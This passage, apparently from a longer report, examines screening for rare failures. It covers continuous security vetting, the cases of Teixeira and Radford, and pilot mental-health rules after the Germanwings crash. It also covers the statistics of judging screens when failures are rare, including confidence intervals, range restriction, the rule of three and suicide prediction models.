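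It did not show that those 100 people would have harmed anyone. The criterion was an adjudicator's decision, which is based on the same kinds of records that produce the alerts. PERSEREC's studies of recruits in the 1980s had the same weakness. Since then, officials have mostly described the program by how many people it covers, how many alerts it produces and how much earlier it finds problems. These figures don't measure predictive validity. To measure it, researchers would have to take everyone enrolled on a given date and compare later security violations among people with and without alerts. No such study appears to have been published.

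If a hypothetical 2 percent of the 3.6 million people produced a valid alert each year, and they included all of the year's two or so new spies, about one alert in 36,000 would concern a future spy. The alerts may still be worth investigating, since an arrest for assault or a hidden bankruptcy can matter even without espionage, and early help may keep a problem from growing.

Continuous vetting would probably have done little about Hasan. He had no known criminal contacts or foreign travel, and the Army praised him in its records. Vetting might have found Alexis's 2010 arrest. It would probably have missed his call to the Newport police, because officers did not arrest him and police reports of such calls do not normally enter a national database.

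### Attacks and leaks since 2021

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. The next year he began posting classified information, including reports on the war in Ukraine, to an online group of video game players. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, about 18 months after the Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared workforce in continuous vetting. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

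Teixeira's high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talking about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of it. This was a warning, but it suggested a risk of violence, and what Teixeira did was leak documents. The suspension looks like a sign of the leak only in hindsight.

The warnings at work were much more specific. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had seen Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and had told him to stop. The next month he asked detailed questions about material he did not need for his job, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading such material again. Some people who knew about this behavior chose not to tell security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general judged that reporting him would probably have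 ended the leaks several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Continuous vetting could not have replaced that report, because reading files on an office computer and posting about them online create no arrest record or bad debt. Software on the Air Force's own network could have detected the problem by comparing what Teixeira opened with what his job required. The FBI also acted on a tip in the case of Nathan Laatsch at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

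Police say that Sergeant Quornelius Radford shot and wounded five fellow soldiers at Fort Stewart, Georgia, on August 6, 2025. Local officers had arrested him for drunk driving in May, but his commanders said they learned of the arrest only after the shooting. Automated checks are meant to find such records, and a prompt alert would have corrected this failure to share information. His commander might then have referred him for treatment or talked to him about what else was wrong. But many soldiers are arrested for drunk driving and hardly any of them shoot their colleagues, so the alert would have given his commander little reason to expect an attack.

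## Pilot mental-health screening after Germanwings, 2015 to 2026

Some medical information about Andreas Lubitz never reached his employer, just as Quornelius Radford's commanders did not know about an arrest. On March 24, 2015, Lubitz was the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. He waited until the captain left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked. The Airbus hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people aboard. In the previous five weeks, four doctors had signed him off work, and one of them had suspected psychosis.

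### What the medical file contained

According to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, Lubitz first became ill in August 2008, just after he passed Lufthansa's pilot selection. Lufthansa tested applicants' ability and personality, and accepted 384 of 6,530 that year. Lubitz developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts, broke off his flight training in November and took antidepressants from January to July 2009.

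Lufthansa's aeromedical center refused to renew Lubitz's medical certificate in April 2009 and again on July 14. By then his psychiatrist had declared him "entirely healthy". The center's own psychiatrist agreed, relying on a written report and phone conversations with the people who had treated him. On July 28 the center issued a certificate that would become invalid if his depression returned, but it did not require him to see a psychiatrist again or have more frequent checks. He passed every later examination, the last in July 2014.

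That December he began seeing doctors about poor sleep and failing eyesight, but several eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. In February 2015 a private physician referred him for treatment of an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder, and a psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant. On March 10 the same physician suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. Two days later the physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash.

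Germanwings never received that certificate or two earlier ones. Lubitz did take sick leave from March 16 to 22, and he flew again on March 23. He had flown on 35 days since the start of December, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern.

None of the co-pilot's doctors told the airline or the aviation authority that he was ill. The BEA thought the doctors probably knew his profession and assumed he would stay at home. In Germany a doctor who breached confidentiality could go to prison for up to a year. The law made an exception for imminent danger but did not define when a sick pilot posed such a danger. Canada, Israel and Norway required doctors to report pilots whose health endangered others.

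The diagnosis remains uncertain because Lubitz's relatives and private doctors declined to speak to the investigators. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records were consistent with psychotic depression that began in December 2014, but they could not rule out other disorders.

### Why the routine examination could not find it

An airline pilot of Lubitz's age had a medical examination once a year. The psychiatric part consisted of conversation and observation. Examiners at the Lufthansa center asked pilots how they felt, whether they slept well or took medication, and whether they had been through a divorce or a death in the family. The examiners knew Lubitz had been depressed, but nothing he said worried them.

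Andreas Lubitz's last examination took place about five months before his new symptoms began, so even a perfect test that day would probably have passed him. His history of depression did not single him out either, since about 10 percent of people report having had a period of depression. An examination in March 2015 would have relied on him to report his symptoms honestly, unless the doctor had tested his blood for antidepressants. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, similarly concluded in its *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* that examiners miss most conditions that arise between examinations unless the pilot reports them.

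The rules required pilots who became ill to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner. Lubitz had strong financial reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and if he became permanently unfit to fly, he would have lost his income and received a single payment of about €59,000. In December 2014 he complained in an email that the condition on his medical certificate made it hard to insure himself against that loss. The condition was meant to guard against a relapse, but it increased the money he stood to lose by reporting one. If he was psychotic, he may also have been unable to judge his own fitness.

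### How rare deliberate crashes are

The BEA searched for earlier events since 1980 in which a crew member crashed an airliner on purpose, may have done so, or endangered a flight because of a mental disorder. It found 12, five of which caused no deaths. The table below lists the fatal passenger flights from that list in which deliberate action was established or suspected, plus Germanwings and three crashes the BEA did not include (Malaysia Airlines, China Eastern and Air India).

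| Airline and year | Deaths | Deliberate action by a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | 24 | Established; the captain had schizophrenia |
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | Established |
| SilkAir, 1997 | 104 | Uncertain; investigators found no technical cause |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | 217 | Uncertain; the co-pilot pushed the nose down for unknown reasons |
| LAM Mozambique, 2013 | 33 | Established |
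| Malaysia Airlines, 2014 | 239 | Uncertain; the official inquiry could not determine the cause |
| Germanwings, 2015 | 150 | Established |
| China Eastern, 2022 | 132 | Uncertain; press reports cited flight data suggesting deliberate inputs |
| Air India, 2025 | 260 | Uncertain; the preliminary report did not say why the fuel switches moved to cutoff |

Airlines made very roughly a billion flights between 1980 and 2025. If they employed 200,000 pilots on average, that is about 9 million pilot-years. On these round figures, the four established cases amount to one per 250 million flights, or one per 2.3 million pilot-years. If all nine cases were deliberate, the rate would be about one per 110 million flights, or one per million pilot-years.

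If every pilot took an annual test with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate, the test would wrongly flag between 55,000 and 130,000 pilots for each one it correctly stopped. Even this estimate assumes that the intention to crash is detectable on the day of the test.

Aviation doctors usually work with a much looser limit called the 1 percent rule. It allows a pilot to fly if the chance of sudden incapacitation, for instance from a heart attack, is no more than 1 percent a year. The calculation runs as follows:

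1. The target for fatal accidents is one in 10 million flying hours.
2. Medical incapacitation may cause at most a hundredth of these, or one in a billion hours.
3. Incapacitation is dangerous only in the critical phases of flight, which make up at most a tenth of the total. This raises the limit to one in 100 million hours.
4. The second pilot fails to take over at most 1 percent of the time, which raises it to one in a million hours.
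5. A year has about 10,000 hours, so the limit is 1 percent a year.

The BEA pointed out that step 4 does not hold for a pilot who locks his colleague out. Without that step, the limit falls by a factor of 100, to one in 10,000 a year. The BEA suggested a target at least that strict for mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash. Step 3 arguably fails as well, because Lubitz began his descent from cruising altitude, and dropping both steps would lower the limit to one in 100,000 a year. The average pilot is well within both limits, but nobody has enough data to say whether the same is true of a pilot who has recovered from severe depression. The BEA acknowledged that its target might be hard to reach.

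### Europe adds an assessment, and America declines

The EASA task force made six recommendations in July 2015. It considered a psychological evaluation essential before a pilot entered airline service, but found no evidence that repeating it would add anything. It also favored random testing for drugs and alcohol. Of 31 commercial accidents with medical causes between 1980 and 2011, 20 had psychiatric causes, and drugs or alcohol accounted for 60 percent of those. Laboratory tests detect these substances directly, so they do not depend on what a pilot reports.

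Most of this became law in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018). Airlines must ensure that pilots undergo a psychological assessment before they begin regular service, both to identify their "psychological attributes and suitability" and to make interference with safe flight less likely. Small operators may assess their pilots internally. Airlines must also offer every pilot a confidential, non-punitive support program and have a procedure for detecting the misuse of alcohol and drugs, while national inspectors carry out alcohol tests.

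Lubitz would probably have passed such an assessment, since he passed Lufthansa's in 2008 and fell ill a few months later. The new rule mainly added a psychological evaluation for pilots who had paid for their own training and had never had one. The British pilots' union, BALPA, doubted that reliable tests existed for the purpose. Applicants can also distort their answers, as they do on other personality tests.

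The United States decided against compulsory psychological tests for pilots. In May 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a committee of aviation and medical experts, which found no convincing evidence that routine testing would improve safety. The Aerospace Medical Association, an international body, had already advised that in-depth testing of all pilots was "neither productive nor cost effective", because serious mental illness is rare and its onset is hard to predict. It recommended that examiners pay more attention to common problems such as grief, anxiety and heavy drinking, which are easier to notice and treat.

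The FAA gave its medical examiners more training in spotting warning signs. Its administrator, Michael Huerta, wanted to reduce stigma so that pilots would be "more likely to self-report, get treated and return to work", according to 50SKYSHADES's *The FAA says airline pilots don't need psychological testing*. American examiners still form an impression of each pilot's mental state during the ordinary medical exam. Europe added one assessment at the start of a pilot's career but, like the United States, did not adopt in-depth psychological tests for every pilot every year.

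### Has the European assessment worked?

The 2018 regulation required EASA to report on the effectiveness of the new measures by August 2022. The agency collected data through its *Survey on implementation of provisions concerning support programmes, psychological assessment* (2023) and published its evaluation in January 2024. Franklin (2024) summarized the results for the agency in *Peer Support Evaluation*. Most airlines that replied had implemented the measures, though some had trouble finding qualified psychologists. There was little data on how pilots used the measures, and it was too early to say whether they worked.

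The replies came from only about 14 percent of aeroplane operators and 5 percent of helicopter operators. Airlines that had done little may well have been less likely to reply, so the high compliance rate may not be typical. Pilots and cabin crew broadly supported the rules, but some lacked confidence in them and worried about privacy. Three years after the psychological tests became compulsory, EASA also recommended work on their validity.

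MESAFE, a separate EASA project on mental health, reviewed the tests themselves. EASA's *Report on the review of diagnostic measures* concluded that a test alone cannot diagnose a mental disorder and that very few tests have been designed and validated for pilots. A questionnaire may still help an examiner structure an interview.

Deliberate crashes are too rare to test the assessment against directly, even over several decades. At the rates above, a workforce of 100,000 pilots would have one every 10 to 23 years without any assessment, so several decades without one would be weak evidence that the assessment had prevented any. Airlines also rarely employ people who fail the assessment, so there is little data on how those people would have behaved as pilots, a problem known as range restriction. Researchers could more realistically check whether the results predict long absences for mental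 illness or failures in training.

### What pilots do not report

In *Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts*, Wu and colleagues (2016) describe an anonymous online survey, run in 2015, of how common depression was among airline pilots. Of the 3,485 pilots who took part, 1,837 completed the survey. It included the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question questionnaire on symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Among the 1,848 pilots who answered those questions, 233 (12.6 percent) scored above the threshold for depression, and 75 (4.1 percent) reported thoughts of being better off dead or of harming themselves.

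The pilots chose whether to respond, so these percentages may not hold for the profession, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The survey also measured illness, not whether pilots concealed it. But it does show that suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of who will deliberately crash an aircraft. If 4.1 percent of pilots have suicidal thoughts and every deliberate crash came from that group, only about one in 40,000 to 95,000 pilots in the group would cause a crash in a given year.

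Hoffman and colleagues (2022) asked pilots directly about concealment in *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*. Of 3,765 American pilots, 56 percent said they had avoided some form of health care because they feared losing their medical certificate, and 27 percent said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire. The respondents were again self-selected, so pilots with a grievance against the system may have been more likely to reply. The questions covered physical as well as mental health.

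Between 1992 and 1997, when antidepressants grounded American pilots, an American advisory service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised medication. According to the BEA, about 60 percent said they would refuse the drugs and keep flying, 15 percent would take them without telling the FAA, and 25 percent would take sick leave and get treatment. Pilots who intended to follow the rules had less reason to call, so the share of concealers among all pilots diagnosed with depression was probably lower.

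A study of fatal accidents avoided self-selection. It found residues of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, in 61 pilots who died in American civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition on the FAA's official form, and only three of those had reported taking an SSRI. Some of the others may have started treatment after their last examination, and the study covered all of civil aviation, not only airlines.

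### How a penalty lowers sensitivity

Suppose an examination detects 90 percent of depressed pilots who answer honestly and none of those who lie. Its sensitivity among all depressed pilots is then 90 percent multiplied by the share who answer honestly. If that share is a quarter, the same as the share of callers who planned to take sick leave, the sensitivity is 22.5 percent.

Concealment also makes a pass weaker evidence that a pilot is not depressed. If 126 of 1,000 pilots are depressed, the rate in the survey by Wu and colleagues, and all of them answer honestly, the examination finds 113. Assuming no false positives, about 1.5 percent of the pilots who pass are then depressed. If only a quarter of the depressed pilots answer honestly, the examination finds about 28, and 10 percent of those who pass are depressed, compared with 12.6 percent of all pilots before the examination.

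A stricter medical rule may not bring the usual gain in sensitivity, because pilots know the rule and decide what to disclose. It can ground more pilots who would have flown safely while detecting fewer who are ill. The pilots who hide the most may also be the most seriously ill. The *Report on the review of treatment options* from EASA's MESAFE project warned that mental disorder itself weakens the principle of self-declaration.

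Employers can reduce what workers lose by disclosing an illness. The BEA visited the French electricity company EDF, which guarantees nuclear plant workers another job at the same salary if they become medically unfit. The company's doctors were confident that workers would tell them about illness, though they had no figures to prove it. The financial incentive to hide illness is clearly smaller there than it was for Lubitz. The BEA recommended that airlines find ways to reduce the effects of losing a license. Insecure work can also discourage reports of other problems. In 2026 EASA warned that worries about contracts and careers might stop some crew from reporting fatigue, according to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*.

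Peer support programs, in which pilots can talk confidentially to trained colleagues, are another attempt to reduce what pilots risk by seeking help. German pilots already had one in 2015, run by the Mayday Foundation, which helped 300 to 400 of them a year. The BEA found no record that Lubitz had contacted the program. The BEA also could not collect precise figures on whether such programs work, partly because they keep their cases confidential.

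### Easing the rules or excluding more pilots

American policy has moved toward letting pilots fly while they receive treatment. The FAA began allowing four SSRIs under medical supervision in 2010, and in 2024 it added three SNRIs, another class of antidepressants. In April 2024, an FAA advisory committee on mental health and medical clearances made 24 recommendations, including a way for pilots to disclose conditions they had hidden without being punished and looser rules on reporting talk therapy. The Mental Health in Aviation Act, which the House of Representatives passed in September 2025, would direct the FAA to revise its rules to encourage disclosure and treatment.

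The best safety data the BEA found came from Australia, which has let pilots fly on antidepressants since 1987. A ten-year study compared 481 certificate holders taking antidepressants with a matched group who were not. Those taking them had 18 accidents and 113 incidents, while the matched group had 15 accidents and 131 incidents, with no significant difference between the groups. These results are reassuring about everyday flying but provide almost no evidence about deliberate crashes, because even at the BEA's limit of one in 10,000 a year, a group of that size would be expected to produce only about half a crash in ten years.

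Supporters of strict exclusion can point out that a rule permanently barring anyone who had suffered severe depression would have ended Lubitz's career in 2009. Instead, he regained his certificate within weeks of finishing his medication, on a psychiatrist's assurance that he had recovered. Allowing pilots to fly on antidepressants would not have made him fit to fly in March 2015, because international guidance excludes pilots with suicidal intent or a history of psychotic symptoms.

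But such a rule would also have excluded many people who recovered and never harmed anyone, and it would have given every depressed pilot already flying a stronger reason to hide it. The case for easing the rules is stronger for common, treatable conditions, because a supervised pilot is easier to ground than one whose illness nobody knows about. That case assumes pilots will disclose more if the penalty is lighter, which is plausible, but the surveys asked pilots about their fears and did not measure disclosure before and after a rule change.

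The BEA recommended that European authorities define when pilots could fly while taking antidepressants, and that anyone with a history of mental illness be certified with specific follow-up, which might include regular psychiatric evaluations. This concentrates effort on a higher-risk group, but the follow-up would have to penalize pilots as little as possible, because the condition on Lubitz's certificate had made it harder for him to get insurance. The BEA also wanted clear rules requiring doctors to report dangerous patients. Such a duty might have stopped Lubitz, since at least one doctor had seen how ill he was, but it could also lead some pilots to avoid doctors.

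### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members, including a qualified pilot, in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in and can open the door if something goes wrong. This protects passengers without anyone having to know which pilot is dangerous, much like the American nuclear program's rule that two people with interim certificates may never form a team.

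Some airlines had required two people in the cockpit since the attacks of September 11, 2001, originally so that a pilot did not have to leave the seat to check who was at the door. The stronger doors introduced after those attacks were meant to keep hijackers out, and regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside. The BEA did not recommend making the doors easier to open from the cabin, because that would have weakened the protection against hijackers. In 2012, the locks also helped a JetBlue crew keep out a captain who had become psychotic in flight and left the cockpit.

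The two-person cockpit rule would not stop every deliberate crash. In two of the four established cases, Japan Airlines and Royal Air Maroc, the other pilot was in the cockpit and could not prevent it. In the other two, LAM and Germanwings, the pilot was alone behind a locked door. A flight attendant in the cockpit might have opened the door or deterred the pilot by being there, but the pilot could also have overpowered the attendant.

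Europe relaxed the two-person cockpit recommendation in 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. German airlines dropped the rule the following year, while US airlines kept it. The main objection was that swapping crew could keep the cockpit door open longer and brought in an extra person who might be a threat. German pilot and cabin crew unions had already suggested abolishing the rule in 2015.

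The EASA task force had found no reported incident caused by a flight attendant in the cockpit, even in countries that had used the procedure for years, so the objection to the rule rested on a danger that had not been observed. The case for the rule was based on two crashes in which the pilot had been alone. Neither argument had a measured rate behind it. An airline that drops the rule relies more on its doctors and support programs to identify a pilot who might do what Lubitz did.

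## Measuring a screen when almost nobody fails, 2015 to 2026

Airlines argued about the two-person cockpit without a measured rate on either side, and most employers who screen for rare failures are in a similar position. To judge how informative a flag is, they need the screen's sensitivity and its false positive rate. They can measure the false positive rate fairly well because harmless employees are plentiful. Sensitivity, the share of failures the screen catches, is much harder to measure because it can be estimated only from the few people who fail.

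### What ten failures can show

Suppose that ten employees of an agency turn out to be spies, and that a screen had flagged seven of them. The simplest estimate of the screen's sensitivity is 70 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far off that estimate might be, and is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time. In the exact version for small counts, the lower limit is the sensitivity at which the screen would have had a 2.5 percent chance of flagging seven or more of the ten. The upper limit is the sensitivity at which it would have had a 2.5 percent chance of flagging seven or fewer.

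If a screen detects seven of ten spies, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 35 to 93 percent, so it could miss almost two-thirds of spies or only 7 percent. With 70 detections out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60 and 79 percent. But only about two known American spies a year began spying while holding a clearance, so collecting 100 cases would take half a century, and the government would have changed its screening several times during that period.

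Ordinary advice on sample size does not help when failures are this rare. In the IC Behavioral and Social Sciences Research Group's *Guidelines for Personnel Security Research* (2012), scientists from the US intelligence agencies advise that samples of more than 400 people give acceptable confidence intervals for most populations. In a footnote, they make an exception for espionage because a random sample would probably contain too few cases to analyze.

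### People the employer never sees fail

An employer that rejects people also can't learn whether they would have failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 recruits, the screen flagged 170, of whom 80 would fail, and passed 830, of whom 20 would fail. An employer that rejects all 170 sees only the 20 failures among 830. A worthless screen could produce the same record in a different group of 1,000, in which only 24 would fail. Flagging 170 of them at random would remove about four future failures and leave about 20 among the other 830. The US Army could check its psychiatrists' judgments only because it later admitted many of the men they had rejected.

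Employers often hire some people with mediocre scores, which gives researchers a narrow range of scores to compare with later performance. This range restriction usually makes the correlation among employees weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists have a standard correction:

*R* = *rU* / √[1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)]

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores (how widely they spread around their average) divided by that of the people hired. Suppose that among those hired, scores correlate at 0.20 with supervisors' later ratings and have a standard deviation of 5, compared with 10 among all applicants. Then *U* is 2, and the corrected correlation is 0.40 / √1.12, or about 0.38.

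The formula assumes that the relation between score and outcome follows a straight line over the whole range, that outcomes vary as much around the line at low scores as at high ones, and that the employer selected people by this score alone. None of these assumptions fits security screening well. A rare failure either happens or doesn't, and its probability may rise steeply only among the worst scorers, whom employers reject. Clearance adjudicators also consider the whole person, so applicants they accept despite a bad sign probably had something else in their favor. The true correlation could therefore be higher or lower than the corrected one.

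The correction also adds no data. If the correlation of 0.20 came from 50 employees, its confidence interval would run from −0.08 to 0.45 before correction and from −0.16 to 0.71 after it.

Correlations are also hard to interpret when failure is rare. The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph catches eight of ten spies, but the correlation between failing the test and being a spy is only about 0.06.

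### Failures missing from the record

Some failures go unnoticed. The National Research Council suggested estimating the base rate of espionage by adding up the known spies, those the government had caught but kept secret, and an estimate of those it had never caught. That last number is a guess, and it affects sensitivity as well as the base rate. If ten more spies in the example above were never caught, and the screen had flagged two of them, its sensitivity would be 9 out of 20, or 45 percent, rather than 70 percent.

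Undetected spies are probably harder to flag than known ones. The council cited a study in which the authorities had caught 38 percent of the known spies since 1978 on their first attempt at espionage. A screen that flags such clumsy offenders might do much worse against careful ones. Agencies may investigate flagged employees more closely and so discover a larger share of the spies the screen flagged than of those it missed. This would also make the screen look more sensitive than it is.

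Successful prevention has the opposite effect. Suppose the employer in the example hires all 1,000 recruits and gives the 170 it flagged help that prevents half of their 80 failures. It then records 40 failures among the flagged recruits and 20 among the rest. The apparent sensitivity falls from 80 to 67 percent and the positive predictive value from 47 to 24 percent, although the screen flagged the same people. Screening can also deter people from spying, so the base rate may depend on the policy researchers are trying to evaluate.

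### What a clean record can rule out

A program in which nobody has failed provides no estimate of sensitivity, but it does put a limit on how common failure can be. Suppose each of *n* trials has the same chance *p* of failure, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a completely clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

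(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When no failures occur in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 3 percent, and the exact equation gives 2.95 percent.

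If a reliability program records no sabotage in 20,000 person-years of service, such as 2,000 people observed for ten years, the upper limit on its sabotage rate is 3/20,000, or about one act per 6,700 person-years. That is 300 times the known rate of new spies among clearance holders, about one per 2 million person-years. To rule out any rate above one in 2 million, a program would need 6 million person-years without sabotage. The Air Force's nuclear reliability program, with 12,000 members, would take 500 years to reach that total.

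Like the perfect record of the Navy's threat management unit, 20,000 person-years without known sabotage do not show that the program prevented anything. The limit of one in 6,700 assumes that investigators would recognize all sabotage. If they would recognize only half, the limit doubles to about one in 3,300. It also assumes that person-years are independent, but one recruiter may turn several colleagues, and a war or a round of layoffs may affect everyone at once. Twenty years without a known case are weak evidence about the risk in a year with very different conditions.

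Small audits can also miss many spies. According to the guidelines from the intelligence agencies' scientists, estimating a percentage to within 5 points in a population of 100,000 requires a sample of 383. If an agency of that size thoroughly investigated 383 randomly chosen employees and found no spies, the upper limit on the proportion of spies in its workforce would be about 0.8 percent, or roughly 780 people.

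### Suicide after psychiatric hospitalization

Suicide is also rare, but it is far more common than espionage, and governments record most of the deaths, so researchers have been able to measure how well large computer models predict it. Kessler, Warner and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Suicides After Psychiatric Hospitalization in US Army Soldiers*, studied 53,769 hospitalizations between 2004 and 2009. In the 12 months after discharge, 68 of the soldiers killed themselves, a rate about 14 times that of the Army as a whole.

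The researchers built 421 possible predictors from 38 Army and Defense Department data systems, using information such as age, prescriptions, criminal offenses, registered pistols and earlier suicide attempts. They used machine learning to search the data for the combination that predicted best. Their chosen model kept 73 predictors, and they tested it by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and checks it on the rest. They then ranked the hospitalizations by predicted risk.

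| | Suicide within 12 months | No recorded suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk 5% | 36 | 2,653 | 2,689 |
| All others | 32 | 51,048 | 51,080 |
| Total | 68 | 53,701 | 53,769 |

The 5 percent of hospitalizations with the highest predicted risk accounted for 53 percent of the suicides. Suicide followed about one in 75 of these hospitalizations, a positive predictive value of only 1.3 percent, compared with one in 1,600 of the others. This is a very strong result by the standards of the field, but flagging the top 5 percent would still miss almost half of the suicides.

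The model's sensitivity is uncertain. The top 5 percent by predicted risk accounted for 36 of the 68 suicides, which gives an exact confidence interval of about 40 to 65 percent. When Kessler and colleagues split the deaths by date, the top 5 percent accounted for 39 percent of the earlier suicides and 70 percent of the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant because each half contained so few deaths. A conventional model with the same 73 predictors appeared to catch 62 percent, but the researchers attributed the improvement to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data.

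The records were also incomplete. The study did not count suicides after a soldier left active duty, which happened within a year of the hospitalization in about 22,000 cases. It followed soldiers for only about six months on average.

The same research program built another model, for soldiers who had seen a mental health specialist as outpatients, and tested whether it kept working in later years. Kessler, Stein and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting suicides after outpatient mental health visits*, reported that a version based on 2004–2007 data predicted suicides in 2008 and 2009 consistently. A version based on 2008–2009 data was less stable when they applied it to 2010–2012.

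### What the reviews found

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most of them, no more than 1 percent of the people flagged died by suicide. The reviewers judged the models unready for clinical use.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that machine learning did no better than the older questionnaires. They combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the cohort studies, models flagged 45 percent of the people who died by suicide and 5 percent of those who did not. At those studies' average base rate of 0.7 percent a year, this gives a positive predictive value of 6 percent.

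Spittal and colleagues also found that a study's design could make a model look much better than it was. Models identified 82 percent of self-harm cases in studies that compared people known to have harmed themselves with selected controls, often in similar numbers, but 46 percent in studies that followed whole groups. Sampling equal numbers of cases and controls also inflates the positive predictive value, because it makes the outcome more common in the sample than in the population. Studies that compare caught spies with loyal colleagues have the same problem. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

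Shorter forecasts also produce more false positives for each correct prediction, because the event is less likely to happen in a shorter period. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk of suicide over the next few days, which is much lower than the risk over a whole year. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, calculated that a typical assessment of patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital would produce about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, 220 over a month and 4,600 over a single day, though the daily figure is only a rough estimate. A security officer who wants to know whether an employee will attack this week would likewise face more false positives than one forecasting over a year.

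The authors argue that this limit is structural, so better methods are unlikely to remove it. They recommend asking what is driving a patient's crisis and what would help, instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. But they accept that models might help health services direct prevention toward higher-risk groups.

### Cheap help and exclusion

Defenders of the models argue that a prediction can be useful even when its positive predictive value is low. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, point out that this value depends on the threshold for flagging someone, and that the right threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag does no harm and the help it brings has other benefits, many false positives may be acceptable. They also prefer that doctors see a probability rather than a label. Fazel helped to develop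 several such tools, but the argument does not depend on how good those tools are.

A predicted probability is useful only if it is well calibrated, which means that about 2 percent of the people given a 2 percent risk have the outcome. Models can achieve this for rare events, although the probabilities they give will usually be low. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, on a new version of an Oxford tool for people with severe mental illness, reports good calibration but low positive predictive values at every threshold.

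In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate a model has to be to justify the cost of two interventions. The first, a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, cost $96 per person and cut suicide attempts by 17 percent. The second, a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, cost $1,088 and cut them by 53 percent. The safety plan was worth its cost if at least 0.07 percent of the people flagged, or about one in 1,400, would otherwise die by suicide. Therapy required 0.2 percent. The Army hospital model, at 1.3 percent, is well above both thresholds, although Ross and colleagues calculated them for ordinary primary care patients.

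The estimates of benefit come from trials, many of them with people already known to be suicidal, and people flagged by a computer might respond differently. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using any suicide model improved patients' outcomes. Spittal and colleagues also object that most people who will die by suicide are not flagged, so a hospital that gives intensive treatment only to high scorers withholds it from more than half of the patients who will die. This is a strong argument against using a score to deny help, but a weaker one against giving high scorers extra help when everyone gets good care.

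Another reason the Army results support extra help is that many of the "false positives" needed it anyway. At least one other serious outcome, such as a suicide attempt, a fatal accident or another hospitalization, followed 46 percent of the highest-risk hospitalizations. But Kessler and colleagues warned that intensive follow-up could draw commanders' attention and damage soldiers' careers. *SAFEGUARD* describes a newer Army system that uses machine learning to direct help to high-risk soldiers, and notes that service members often don't seek help because they fear for their careers.

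None of this justifies exclusion. If the Army had discharged every soldier in the top 5 percent of predicted risk, it could have ended the careers of as many as 74 others for each soldier who would have died. That soldier might still have died after discharge, but the Army's statistics would not have included the death.

The case for cheap help is weaker when the failure is as rare as espionage. Suppose a screen placed 53 percent of future spies in the top 5 percent of scores, as the Army model did with suicides. At the known rate of espionage, about one flagged employee in 190,000 would begin spying in a given year. Follow-up at $96 per flagged employee would cost about $18 million for each future spy reached, and nobody knows whether a phone call makes spying less likely. An employer would have to justify the program mainly by what it did for people with debts, illnesses or drinking problems.

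### Ways around the shortage of failures

Researchers who observe too few failures often study a more common event instead, called a proxy outcome. Security researchers have used rule violations, discharges for misconduct and lost clearances as proxies. Researchers can estimate precisely how well a screen predicts a proxy, but that estimate is useful for the rare event only if the screen predicts both about equally well.

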